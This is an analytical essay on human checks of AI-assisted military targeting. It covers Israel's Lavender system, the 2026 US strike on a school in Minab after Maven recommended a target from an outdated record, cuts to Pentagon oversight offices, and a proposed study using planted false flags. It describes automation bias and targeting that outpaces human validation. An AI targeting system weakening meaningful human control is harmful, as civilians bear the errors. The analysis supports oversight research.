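The Israeli army says its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions. In Gaza, the dispute is about whether people followed this procedure in any meaningful way.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. They said that approving a target could take about twenty seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

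The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It had earlier publicised a different system, the Gospel, which helps produce targets quickly.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would have been wrong. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors. But people whose names were marked were not necessarily attacked, and no outsider has seen logs of how long analysts spent on each name.

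Both sides agree that software helped process intelligence for targeting and that the army had a rule requiring human checks. They disagree about how good the checks were and what Lavender's output was. Neither account shows how many deaths a proper check would have prevented, because the tolerance for civilian casualties, which people set, was reportedly also high.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is better documented. Defense One (2026) reports that the rule requires humans to select all targets. This is stricter than the wording of the 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, but a planned missile strike on fixed coordinates should involve a human choice under either version.

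On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead.

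Air Force Times reports that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, nevertheless created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

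The senators' letter cites reports that an analyst recorded as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An extra vetting step was optional, and The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. If skipping that step on the first day of a campaign is unthinkable, as a former senior intelligence official said, it is odd that the step was optional.

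President Trump at first blamed Iran. ProPublica reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. Central Command later appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, but declined to discuss AI's role with the Washington Post, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The investigator delivered the findings in April. By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a publication date. According to KEYT, a US official told CNN that the delay came from the need to look further into failures that went back years.

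**The part played by AI.** The Maven targeting software certainly played a role in the wider campaign. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March that it combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and proposed ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The accounts of its role at Minab seem to conflict:

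- In March, officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and human error a likely one, according to the New York Times article carried as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its own sources. It adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.
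- In October, as EconoTimes summarises it, Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

These accounts can all be true. Somebody failed to update a record, Maven carried the record into a list of recommended targets, and people approved the list. The humans and the machine failed together, so blaming only one of them leaves out part of the explanation. Staff showed automation bias if they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current.

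The accounts don't establish whether the strike would have happened without AI. Planners working by hand would have started from the same wrong record, but they would have worked more slowly. Bloomberg reports that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and Defense One argues that the software let the process run faster than people could validate its steps.

Analysts probably had time to check the images. If comparing a recent satellite image of a site with an older one takes twenty minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, which ten analysts on twelve-hour shifts could finish in under three days. They could have started with the sites with the oldest records. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

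On the present evidence, a policy existed and people seem to have followed its central procedure, since a person selected the target. In October, retired General David Petraeus said he thought a human had made the final call. He may well be right, but that is little comfort, because human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as witnesses told Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

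One disaster can't show how often such checks fail, because reviewers may have removed several other schools from the same list and nobody publishes that number. The clearest change in procedure came after the deaths, when, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. There is no public evidence yet on whether the new checks catch more errors.

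### Cuts to the offices that check

Any effect a policy has can also fade when the people who enforce it leave. This has already happened in the United States.

| Office | What has already happened | What was only proposed or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025 | None reported |
| Operational testing office (DOT&E) | It lost staff, and GAO found that this limited its oversight | A budget request to cut its funding by two-thirds |
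| Office for responsible AI | Only three of its ten posts had staff in February 2026 | GAO's recommendation that the department address staffing |

The first row is the most relevant to Minab. The centre exists to help commanders avoid harming civilians. The Intercept (2026) cites a report that its staff had fallen to nine, and two defence officials confirmed in July that the number had not changed. Officials also said that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including Minab. ProPublica describes the civilian-protection mission as "dissolved", which is too strong if nine people still work there, although the difference may matter little to a commander who needs urgent advice.

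Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked this to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. This is the closest thing to public evidence that weaker oversight changed a decision, but it does not prove it. If the specialists had assessed the site, they might have found the school, or they might have worked from the same outdated record.

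Congress created the office, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes, but the office still lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A law requiring an office to exist is therefore weak protection unless it also sets a minimum number of staff or a task the office must complete, such as reviewing every target near a school.

The department cut off Anthropic rather than accept two restrictions in the company's terms, which suggests that officials expect written limits to matter. They would have had little reason to refuse the terms if they didn't intend to comply with contracts. But a company can complain if the department breaks a limit in a contract, while limits in the department's own policy depend on offices like the three in the table.

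### Why cause is hard to show

If wrongful strikes fell by half in the two years after a ministry issued an ethical policy, there would still be several reasons not to conclude that the policy caused the fall.

Secrecy is the first obstacle to judging whether the policies change behaviour. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how their targeting works, but they also hide its failures, with less justification. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (Airwars, 2026) describes how, five months after Minab, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, while the research group Airwars had documented the names and ages of the dead from public sources. Outsiders mostly hear about policies when ministries announce them and about targeting when it goes badly wrong, so they don't have a representative sample of how armed forces behave.

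Comparison is also difficult. Britain issued JSP 936 to all its defence organisations at once, just as the general in Iraq trained every brigade, so neither left a comparison group. Some British organisations have since done more than others, but those that volunteer for extra ethics training were probably more careful to begin with.

Other things change at the same time as the policies. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff, ordered faster adoption of AI, made Maven a programme of record and went to war with Iran. If the rate of wrongful strikes rose over that period, any of these could be the reason. A war against a different enemy in a different kind of terrain could change the rate on its own.

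Wrongful attacks are also rare. In the earlier example, a unit whose operators reject 90% of false flags could expect 0.6 wrongful attacks a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a policy that halves this rate, researchers would need to observe about 80 units with the policy and 80 without it for a year. Few armies have that many drone units. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would help because near misses are much more common than wrongful attacks, but researchers would still need a comparison group.

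### A study that an army could run

These obstacles mostly disappear if a study measures decisions instead of deaths. Suppose twelve British Army units use the video aid, and all already have the written policy. The Army wants to add three practical measures: a cap of 60 flags an hour for each operator, a second source for every accepted flag, and a regular test on recorded footage. Trainers can visit only three units at a time, so most units would have to wait anyway, and a lottery decides the order.

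| Months | Units with the new measures | Units still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5–6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7–8 | 9 | 3 |
| 9–10 | 12 | 0 |

From the first day, the software plants about two recorded false flags per shift in every unit, or roughly 60 per unit every two months. It also plants some footage of genuine military vehicles, and the usual safeguards for planted footage apply.

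Researchers can then compare each unit's performance after the change with its earlier performance, and with that of units still waiting in the same months. If snow makes everyone worse in January, the waiting units will get worse too, so researchers can separate the effect of the snow from that of the change. If the change raised the share of false flags caught from 70% to 80%, a study of this size would have a better than 90% chance of detecting it, even if the units' averages typically differ by ten percentage points.

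The same study covers all four outcomes to some degree. Training records show whether the measures reached units, the aid's logs show whether units keep to the cap, and the planted errors show whether decisions differ. Near misses give a rough indication of harm. If units keep to the cap but catch no more false flags than before, that would be disappointing, but it might be the most useful result because the Army could then drop the cap and try something else.

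Operators will still know that planted errors exist, which may make them more careful in every unit and so hide part of the benefit. Crews who transfer between units will take their habits with them. A commander whose unit does badly may want to leave the study, so the Army should agree at the start that every unit's results will count, and give the data to a statistician outside the chain of command.

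The Army could publish the percentages without revealing which vehicles the aid misidentifies. If a proper look takes 30 seconds, the two planted false flags would take each operator about a minute a shift.
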